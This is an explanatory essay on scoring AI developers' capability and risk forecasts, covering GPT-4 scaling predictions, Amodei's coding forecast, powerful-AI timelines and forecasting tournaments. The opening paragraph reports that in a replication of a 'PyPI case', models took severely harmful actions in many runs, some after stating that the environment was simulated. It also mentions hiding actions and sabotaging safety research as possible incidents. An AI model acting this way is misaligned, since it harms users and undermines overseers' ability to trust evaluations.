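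More incidents of the same kind would add less information each time, since they would share a cause. An incident in which a model hid what it had done, or sabotaged safety research during ordinary work at the company, would be more informative because it would contradict specific claims in Anthropic's argument, even if it did no damage. In Anthropic's replication of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

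## How accurate have developers' capability forecasts been?

Capability forecasts should be the easiest of a developer's predictions to score, because anyone with access to a model can check whether it writes working programs or proves theorems, whereas nobody can directly observe that a risk is "low". OpenAI has made some very accurate forecasts of narrow technical measures. Company leaders' bolder forecasts have so far mostly come true late or not at all, but most outsiders expected slower progress than occurred, and their errors were often larger.

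### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, it predicted how well the model would do on two measures.

The first was the model's loss, which is its average log score for predicting each next piece of text, with higher loss meaning worse predictions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained much smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It measured their loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c. Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing power a developer used. OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4 shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close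 to the prediction.

The second measure was the model's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. Small models fail most of these problems, so it is hard to predict a large model's pass rate from their raw scores. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate changes more regularly with training compute, C. It roughly follows −E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k), where α and k are positive constants.

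As an example with invented numbers, suppose models with 1/100,000, 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computing power have values of 4.0, 2.8 and 2.0 on the left side of the formula, which correspond to typical pass rates of about 2%, 6% and 14%. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the value by about 0.7. After three more increases, the predicted value for GPT-4 is also about 0.7, which is a pass rate of about 50%.

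OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. This is a little surprising because the small models had solved those problems most often, which gave OpenAI the most data about them.

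OpenAI registered these predictions internally, chose which group to show in its chart and gave no figures for the size of its errors, so outsiders have to trust its account. Still, few predictions by AI developers come with a method, a date and a measured result.

The report also mentions a task on which extrapolation would have failed badly. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet when the result of the bet was misleading, so the task tests for the same outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in people. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI does not report a prediction for this task, and cites it as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

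Even a model's score on a multiple-choice test can be hard to predict from its loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models put on the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. It will choose that answer if the three wrong ones get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them gets 40%. A forecaster who knows only how the probability of the right answer grows with computing power can't tell these cases apart.

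OpenAI promised to register predictions about various capabilities before it trained later large models, and hoped that other developers would do the same. It is unclear whether OpenAI kept this promise. If it registered predictions only internally, outsiders can't use them to judge the company. The nearest public follow-up, in November 2026, consisted of measurements of models that OpenAI had already trained.

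### A trend that suddenly changed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss measurements for the company's models to give outsiders a clearer view of its progress. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

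Pretraining loss did not fall at a steady rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Someone extending the old line from February to December would have predicted a fall of about 0.02, while the new rate gives 0.13.

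This is consistent with OpenAI's success with GPT-4. OpenAI's curve predicted the model's loss given a known training method and amount of computing power. The curve could not predict when OpenAI would find a better method or how much computing power the company would buy, and a forecast of what AI will do by a given date depends on both.

Pachocki also suggested in the post that many fundamental advances in this kind of training could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and that more transformative capabilities should appear once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the recent rate, but almost three years at the old one. The word "conceivably" makes the first claim almost impossible to refute. Outsiders could check the second when the loss reaches that range, although Pachocki would need to say what counts as transformative.

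### Would AI write 90% of the code?

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (June to September). He added that within twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code", though people would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it.

Whether the 90% forecast was right depends on which code it covered. Taken literally, it covered all code, and it was clearly wrong by September 2025. Microsoft, for instance, put the share of its own code at roughly 30% that year. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast in March 2026 and, despite initial skepticism, concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of all lines by then, but this was an impression unsupported by data.

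A more generous reading is that Amodei meant the code at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher whose rule of thumb Kwa used, checked this in October 2025 in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* On a few teams, AI wrote about 90% of the lines added to a shared codebase, but Greenblatt estimated that the company average was closer to 50%. The share was probably closer to 90% if it included every script that people ran once and threw away, though that is hard to measure.

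Greenblatt expected AI's share of Anthropic's merged code to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the forecast. The eightfold rise in code that Kwa used as a starting point suggests that this was about right. If Anthropic's staff had still written as much by hand in the second quarter of 2026 as before the rise, AI would have written seven eighths of the total, or 87.5%. Writing a fifth less by hand would have been enough to bring AI's share to 90%, and staff had probably cut back by much more. If so, the forecast came true at most nine months late.

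AI's share of the code can differ from its share of the useful work. A programmer might have AI write 90 of the 100 lines they used to write each day, or they might keep writing 100 lines by hand and have AI add 900 lines of convenient but unimportant tools. AI writes 90% of the code in both cases. Daring Fireball's main point was that much of the new code is like those 900 lines, in that nobody would have written it without AI.

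If AI really did 90% of the useful work, each person could achieve ten times as much. Greenblatt guessed in October 2025 that the gain for engineers was less than twofold. Kwa's central estimate for mid-2026 was a gain of about 2.5 times, which Anthropic's researchers would see if AI did 60% of their former work.

| Meaning of "90% of the code" | True by autumn 2025? | When it came true |
|---|---|---|
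| All code anywhere | No | Perhaps by March 2026 |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | No, about 50% | Probably by June 2026 |
| All useful lines at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Possibly | Perhaps about on time |
| Useful work at Anthropic | No | Not by mid-2026 |

The last reading is unfair to Amodei, who was talking about code and said programmers would still have plenty to do. But people cared about the forecast mainly as a sign of how much programming AI would automate.

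Amodei gave no probability. Greenblatt suggests that "three to six months" implies about a 65% chance of success within six months. On that assumption, the Brier score is 0.42 if the forecast was false and 0.12 if it was true. Greenblatt also thought he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit if he had recorded his own forecast at the time. One bit means he would have given the actual outcome twice the probability that Amodei did, about 70% instead of 35%. An advantage of that size on a single question could easily be luck.

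Amodei's later statements troubled Greenblatt more. In September 2025, Amodei put the share at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%". In October he told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. He conceded that this applied to many teams and "not uniformly" only when Benioff pressed him. Journalists reported the "absolutely true" claim. Greenblatt concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand statements, even about simple facts, but that precise claims in Anthropic's system cards deserve more trust.

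Scorecards that give each prediction a single verdict lose most of this detail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 90% forecast as missed, which is correct for the deadline but gives it the same grade as a forecast that was wrong by decades.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In the same month, Anthropic made a far more ambitious forecast in its advice to the White House on AI policy: it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, do anything a person can do on a computer, and work for days or weeks without supervision. Its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

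Greenblatt tried to turn this description into something an observer could check. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, he reasoned that such a system should be able to do the following:

* carry out AI research and development with practically no human help, at least as fast as people do it now
* do nearly all the remote research work at any given company in most scientific fields
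* do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

Greenblatt would consider Anthropic's forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously could not do any of these things by the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6% and assumed that Anthropic meant a chance of about 50%.

He also worked out what should happen first if Anthropic was right. He took *AI 2027*, a group of forecasters' detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, and compressed its remaining events into 60% of the time. In the resulting timeline, AI makes research engineers almost 3 times as productive by June 2026. By September, it makes them about 5 times as productive and can complete most engineering tasks that would take a person many months. It automates research engineering almost completely by December 2026 and all AI research by February 2027.

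Actual progress was close to this timeline in June but well behind it by the autumn. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter is close to 3, although it measures researchers' achievements rather than engineering speed. But in August, Anthropic still said that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Those results fall far short of automating an engineer's job, let alone a whole research department.

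Mathematics is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. Amodei's description of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and AI now does this regularly. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) describes an example from September, when OpenAI published AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This problem about fluid flow is one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. But the forecast covers most fields, and success in mathematics, where it has done best, does not show skill in all of them.

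As of early December 2026, the forecast has not failed yet, but probably will. The sudden acceleration in OpenAI's training results is one reason to wait until July before recording a miss.

Even then, a miss would be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's forecast. Suppose an observer thinks that Anthropic's 50% and Greenblatt's 6% are equally likely to be the right probability. The observer should become 65% confident in Greenblatt's figure if powerful AI does not arrive in time, and 89% confident in Anthropic's if it does. Greenblatt also says that a sensible forecast of 50% fails half the time, and that it matters more whether Anthropic admits a miss and changes its views.

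### OpenAI's "research intern"

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI wanted to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might fail completely. OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, that it had met the first goal.

Both the deadline and OpenAI's announcement were public, but OpenAI decided for itself what an intern is. In October, its agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Whether OpenAI succeeded would therefore depend on the definition, since it would have met a 40% standard but just missed a 50% one, which it might have met a month or two later.

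It would not be unusual for a human intern to finish fewer than half of their half-day tasks alone. But the comparison with AI is only approximate, because interns usually learn from their mistakes over a summer, while AI can work in thousands of copies.

A goal also differs from a forecast. Altman didn't say how likely he thought success was, and OpenAI could improve its chances by spending more on the project. Meeting the goal is evidence that the company can plan its research a year ahead, but weaker evidence that it can predict events it doesn't control.

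### Musk's moving deadline

Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, has given dates for even larger claims. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes two of them. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human "probably around the end of next year". On 31 August 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

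The first forecast failed. If "probably" meant a 70% chance, its Brier score is 0.49. The second has not resolved yet, and Marcus doubts it will come true. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars each time, but Musk did not answer.

Marcus accuses Musk of simply pushing back the date, and the dates support the accusation. In April 2024, Musk's deadline for AI smarter than any one person was about 20 months away. In August 2026, his deadline for AI better than everyone at all digital work was 16 months away. The two claims are not quite the same, but the deadline moved back about 24 months in the 28 months between them.

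Anthropic has done better in this respect. It gave the same dates for powerful AI in March and September 2025, so its forecast can be tested in 2027 unless the company changes it first.

### How did outsiders do?

A developer that predicts progress a year too early may seem to have poor judgment until its forecasts are compared with everyone else's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. He found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly the only ones who had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

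Several of the forecasts came from an expert panel called LEAP, which Todd joined in August 2025. One was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Another used METR's time horizon, a measure of how long the tasks are that AI can complete. A model has an 80% time horizon of three hours if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert three hours.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
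|---|---|---|
| Todd: FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
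| *AI 2027*: yearly revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |

The revenue figures are annualised, so they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Todd did better than most of the panel on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd's six-hour forecast for the time horizon also did well, but the prediction that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too optimistic.

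The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. AI solved one less than two years after the survey. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027, and that forecast has a Brier score of 0.86. Todd had assumed that solving hard problems with known answers was much easier than having new ideas.

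Todd attributes some of the other mistakes to two habits. Progress had sped up after 2024, and forecasters did not know whether this would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read test scores too literally. When a test is new, a rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny but can be as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters expected some changes to come later than they did, but most of them, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

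Epoch AI examined an earlier set of forecasts, in which 421 people made predictions about 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts of test scores were mostly accurate.

| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
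| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But even if respondents had tripled the true figure, as the more optimistic ones might have done, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

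The same people also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during 2025. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill, and getting these right depended partly on guessing OpenAI's decisions, such as its precautionary biological rating in July 2025. A fourth question, on whether models had become more dangerous at persuading people, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

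These forecasters did much better than LEAP's on FrontierMath. They predicted 40% for the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, later predicted only 32% for the end of 2026. People who answer a survey from an AI newsletter probably follow AI more closely than the average superforecaster. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters had also expected slower AI progress than specialists did, so skill at predicting elections or wars may not transfer well to a field that changes this fast.

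### Were company leaders only a little too optimistic?

Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders predicted something would happen in six months, an observer who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

This fits the 90% forecast. Eighteen months from March 2025 is September 2026, and AI was probably writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code by June. OpenAI built its AI research intern on time by the company's own standard.

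Todd proposed the rule only for short forecasts, and it is much less useful for longer ones. If leaders are allowed three times as long as they stated, Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI could come true as late as March 2031, and Musk's 2024 prediction couldn't be marked wrong until April 2029. But the long forecasts matter most for safety, and most of them have either failed or not yet resolved.

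The answer also depends on which predictions an evaluator picks. Of the five settled forecasts on AI Forecast Ledger's list in September 2026, four did not come true, including Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, did. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably not typical.

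### Did the critics do better?

Greenblatt, who doubted these forecasts, gave powerful AI only a 6% chance, mainly because it required much faster progress than METR's trend. He calculated from the trend that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. By Todd's account, AI passed the 3-hour figure in April, about eight months early.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts on software engineering already felt much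 too conservative.

She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR had few tasks long enough to test such a capable model, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, about 13 times that estimate.

Marcus was right to doubt Musk's forecast for 2025. But in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that AI then made. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Someone who doubts every bold claim will usually be right, because most such claims fail or come true late, but will miss the important ones that come true.

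Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. Most forecasters considered the scenario much too aggressive, but it was off by less than many cautious forecasts, and it underestimated revenue.

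Greenblatt's conclusion may still be right even though AI exceeded the trend he relied on. He had warned that AI would do worse on real engineering tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tests, which are tidy problems with easily checked answers. He therefore halved METR's time horizons to estimate the time horizons for real tasks.

Forecasts of AI capability may have been far too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI with METR time horizons that others had estimated from a general index of capability. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in practice and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long. The gap also grew between June and October, because OpenAI's actual horizon rose much more slowly than either forecast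 implied.

Naam's comparison may understate progress, because employees choose which tasks they give to AI and may hand over harder ones as the models improve. But even if the true ratio is only 10, an AI that succeeds at two-day tasks in a test would manage real tasks of only an hour or two at the same success rate.

This helps explain why Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, while Naam concludes that the most influential forecasts overestimated it. Todd mostly scored forecasts about tests, mathematics and revenue, while Naam looked at how much research work AI can do alone. Greenblatt underestimated progress on Todd's measures and perhaps overestimated it on Naam's. He expected that by early 2027 AI would complete a full day's engineering work at an AI company more often than not, but in October OpenAI's agents could not yet complete even two-to-four-hour tasks that often.

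The comparisons also rely on much of the same evidence. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* found that 52 of the 71 measurements of AI progress in its sample came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, the comparisons will understate the accuracy of forecasters who expected slow progress and overstate that of company leaders.

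## How much can a short record reveal about judgment of catastrophic risk?

An evaluator can grade dozens of capability forecasts a year, even if the tests behind them are imperfect. Serious harm from a model is much rarer, so the evaluator has very few outcomes for checking how well a developer judges that danger. The developer's capability forecasts can substitute for this evidence only if people who predict test scores well also judge catastrophic risk well.

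### Telling a 5% risk from a 1% risk

Suppose two developers have similarly powerful models. One thinks each release has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and the other thinks the chance is 1%. In the earlier example, where a delay loses 2 units but prevents a possible loss of 100, the first developer should wait and the second should release, so an evaluator would like to know which estimate is right.

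A harmless release has a probability of 0.95 if the first developer is right and 0.99 if the second is. The second probability is about 1.04 times the first, so an observer who started with even odds should be about 51% confident in the second developer's estimate after one harmless release. Ten in a row would raise this to only 60%. A harmful release is five times as likely on the first developer's estimate, so a single one would cancel out the evidence from 39 harmless ones.

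Each release multiplies the odds by a factor, and it is easier to add the natural logarithms of these factors, which are measured in nats. Each harmless release adds ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.0412 nats in favour of 1%, and each harmful one adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609 nats in favour of 5%. Odds of 20 to 1, or about 95% confidence, require ln 20 = 2.996 nats.

If 5% is right, one release in 20 causes serious harm, and the average evidence for 5% from each release is

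0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 ≈ 0.041 nats.

Dividing 2.996 by 0.041 gives about 73 releases. If 1% is right, the average evidence for 1% is

0.99 × 0.0412 − 0.01 × 1.609 ≈ 0.0247 nats,

and the observer needs about 121 releases.

Luck can make the wait longer. After 73 releases with a true risk of 5% each, the observer would have reached odds of 20 to 1 only about half the time, because those odds require at least four harmful releases. About 11% of the time, at most one release would have been harmful, and the observer would still favour the wrong developer.

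The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 implies a pace of about five major releases a year. At that pace, 73 releases take about 15 years and 121 take about 24. The wait is far longer for rarer disasters. If the two estimates were 0.5% and 0.1%, and 0.5% was right, the observer would need about 740 releases, or nearly 150 years.

### Shared causes make the record shorter

These figures assume that the releases are independent, but one developer's models share training methods, safeguards and staff. For almost a year, for instance, the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters affected every model that used them. If it had led to a disaster, several releases would have failed for the same reason. That it apparently didn't is therefore closer to one piece of favorable evidence than to several.

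Under a standard approximation, n releases are as informative as N = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent releases, where m is the number of releases in each group that shares causes and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. The formula is exact for the precision of an average but only a rough guide here. If a developer makes five releases a year and each year's releases form a group, m is 5.

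| Correlation within a year | Independent releases that 73 are worth | Years to get the equivalent of 73 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 41 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 44 |
| 1 | 15 | 73 |

Pooling releases from several companies would produce a large enough record sooner. Five developers with five releases a year each would reach 73 in about three years. But the pooled record would only show how dangerous releases are on average, so an evaluator couldn't use it to tell which company judges them best. The releases would also be less independent than they look, since the companies copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI companies and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

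The danger also changes over these periods. Most of the models in a record of 73 harmless releases would be much weaker than the one the developer was about to release next.

### Why test scores are quicker to judge

Questions about test scores are much more informative because both outcomes are reasonably likely. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance on each question, another gives 40%, and 70% is right. Each question then provides about 0.18 nats of evidence on average, and an observer needs about 16 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the first forecaster. If the second forecaster says 60% instead, the observer needs about 139.

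Forecasting tournaments need a similar number in practice. To find its superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project asked thousands of people over 100 questions in a season of about nine months and picked the most accurate 2% (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). A participant in that project estimates in *the forecasting proficiency test*, a post on the newsletter Telling the Future, that it takes around 100 different questions to distinguish a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one.

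An AI developer could easily answer 100 questions a year about its next models' scores, sales and abilities. So far, the public has far fewer predictions to score. AI Forecast Ledger's list, for example, has five settled predictions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best attempt so far to compare short-run accuracy with views on catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They forecast events ranging from test scores in 2024 to human extinction by 2100, and the institute paid them for accuracy and for persuading one another.

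The experts and superforecasters in the tournament disagreed a lot about the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert saw a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster a 1% chance. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Few people changed their minds during the tournament.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so.

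| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results are much weaker evidence if they share a cause than if they are independent. The experts gave the actual outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, an observer could multiply these ratios and favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected in 2022. An observer who counts them as a single surprise should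 favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Climate technology is part of the reason. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

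Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well because many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the algorithm that extended trends.

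The no-change algorithm always gives catastrophe a probability of zero, so its record is perfect until the first catastrophe happens. A developer that always gives reassurances would have a similar record.

### Accurate forecasters did not agree about the risk

The institute then checked whether forecasters' short-run accuracy correlated with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

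On this evidence, neither people who think the danger is small nor people who think it is large can claim that the better forecasters share their view and that everyone else should therefore adopt it. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one reader named a few forecasters with especially strong records, including the group Samotsvety and the platform Metaculus, whose estimates of AI risk were higher than the average superforecaster's. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that the groups belong to overlapping communities.

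Forecasting skill may still be useful for judging catastrophic risk, since the institute doesn't know the right answers for 2100 and so can't rule this out. If skill does carry over, accurate forecasters should be closer to the truth, but accuracy need not correlate with higher or lower estimates. Suppose the true risk is 3%, the accurate forecasters all say about 3%, and the inaccurate ones are split between 0.1% and 20%. Accuracy would then have no simple link with high or low estimates, and skill would show up instead as a narrower spread among the accurate forecasters' estimates.

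The tournament could also have missed a modest correlation. With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to stand out from chance, and luck in the short-run questions makes any real correlation look smaller. Suppose that 100 questions would measure skill with a reliability of 0.8, meaning that scores from two such sets would have a correlation of 0.8. Then 38 questions would have a reliability of about 0.6, and a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.16. Because some of the questions shared causes, they were equivalent to fewer than 38 independent questions.

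The participants were also unusually good forecasters. The institute's sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile. A study of professional basketball players might find no link between height and success, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, the tournament provides little evidence about whether a very careless forecaster deserves less trust about catastrophes. AI companies' leaders might vary more in forecasting skill than these participants did.

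### From five years to twenty-five

There is good evidence that forecasting skill exists and lasts. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) call it consistent and stable, and report that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any other factor, including intelligence. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* similarly describes superforecasters as reliably accurate across subjects. If so, a company that usually forecasts sales and test scores accurately probably has people who would forecast other things well too.

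But most of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within about a year. Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy looked for records of forecasts at least ten years ahead, and concluded in *How feasible is long range forecasting* that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, the facts needed to check them were often hard to find, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

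*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored one of the few exceptions. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. The last of these forecasts could not be scored until 2022.

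Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted it clearly better than other people did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage on border questions, scoring 0.097 compared with 0.092 for the others. Accuracy also declined with time about two and a half times as fast on the border questions as on the proliferation questions.

This supports the idea that short-run skill carries over to the long run within one subject, but casts doubt on whether it carries over to other subjects. Nuclear proliferation and border disputes are both topics in international politics, yet knowledge was much more useful for predicting one than the other. Predicting a model's test score and predicting whether criminals will use it to attack a power grid are at least as different as those two topics.

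The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and it can't settle much about rare events. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything below 5% to zero. About 65% of their answers were zero, so nobody can tell who would have said 4% and who would have said 0.1%. A ranking of forecasters can also depend on a single catastrophe that didn't occur. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently, the specialists' advantage grew if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

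Small probabilities are also hard to state. A reader of the tournament report noticed that when the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An institute staff member replied that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, but that researchers have barely studied low-probability forecasts. Hardly anybody has had the chance to learn the difference between 1% and 0.01%, whereas somebody who forecasts test scores has had many chances to learn what 70% means.

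### Why capability forecasts still matter

The strongest reason to take capability forecasts into account is that many risk claims depend on them. For example, METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk, mainly because the models had limited abilities. Whether the next model will be safe for the same reason depends partly on how capable it is.

Suppose a developer thinks its next model has a 5% chance of being able to carry out a devastating cyberattack, and a 20% chance of causing one if it is able to. The developer's estimate of the overall risk is then 1%. If the model turns out to have the ability, the risk is 20% by the developer's own figures. If new abilities have repeatedly arrived earlier than this developer predicted, an evaluator has good reason to doubt the 5%, and therefore the 1%, before anything goes wrong. A developer that expects a dangerous ability in three years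 may also not have its safeguards ready if the ability arrives after one.

Outsiders can also use capability forecasts to see how a developer reacts when it is wrong. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* lists frequent small revisions among the best predictors of forecasting skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe several ways to measure this habit, such as how often people revise a forecast and by how much.

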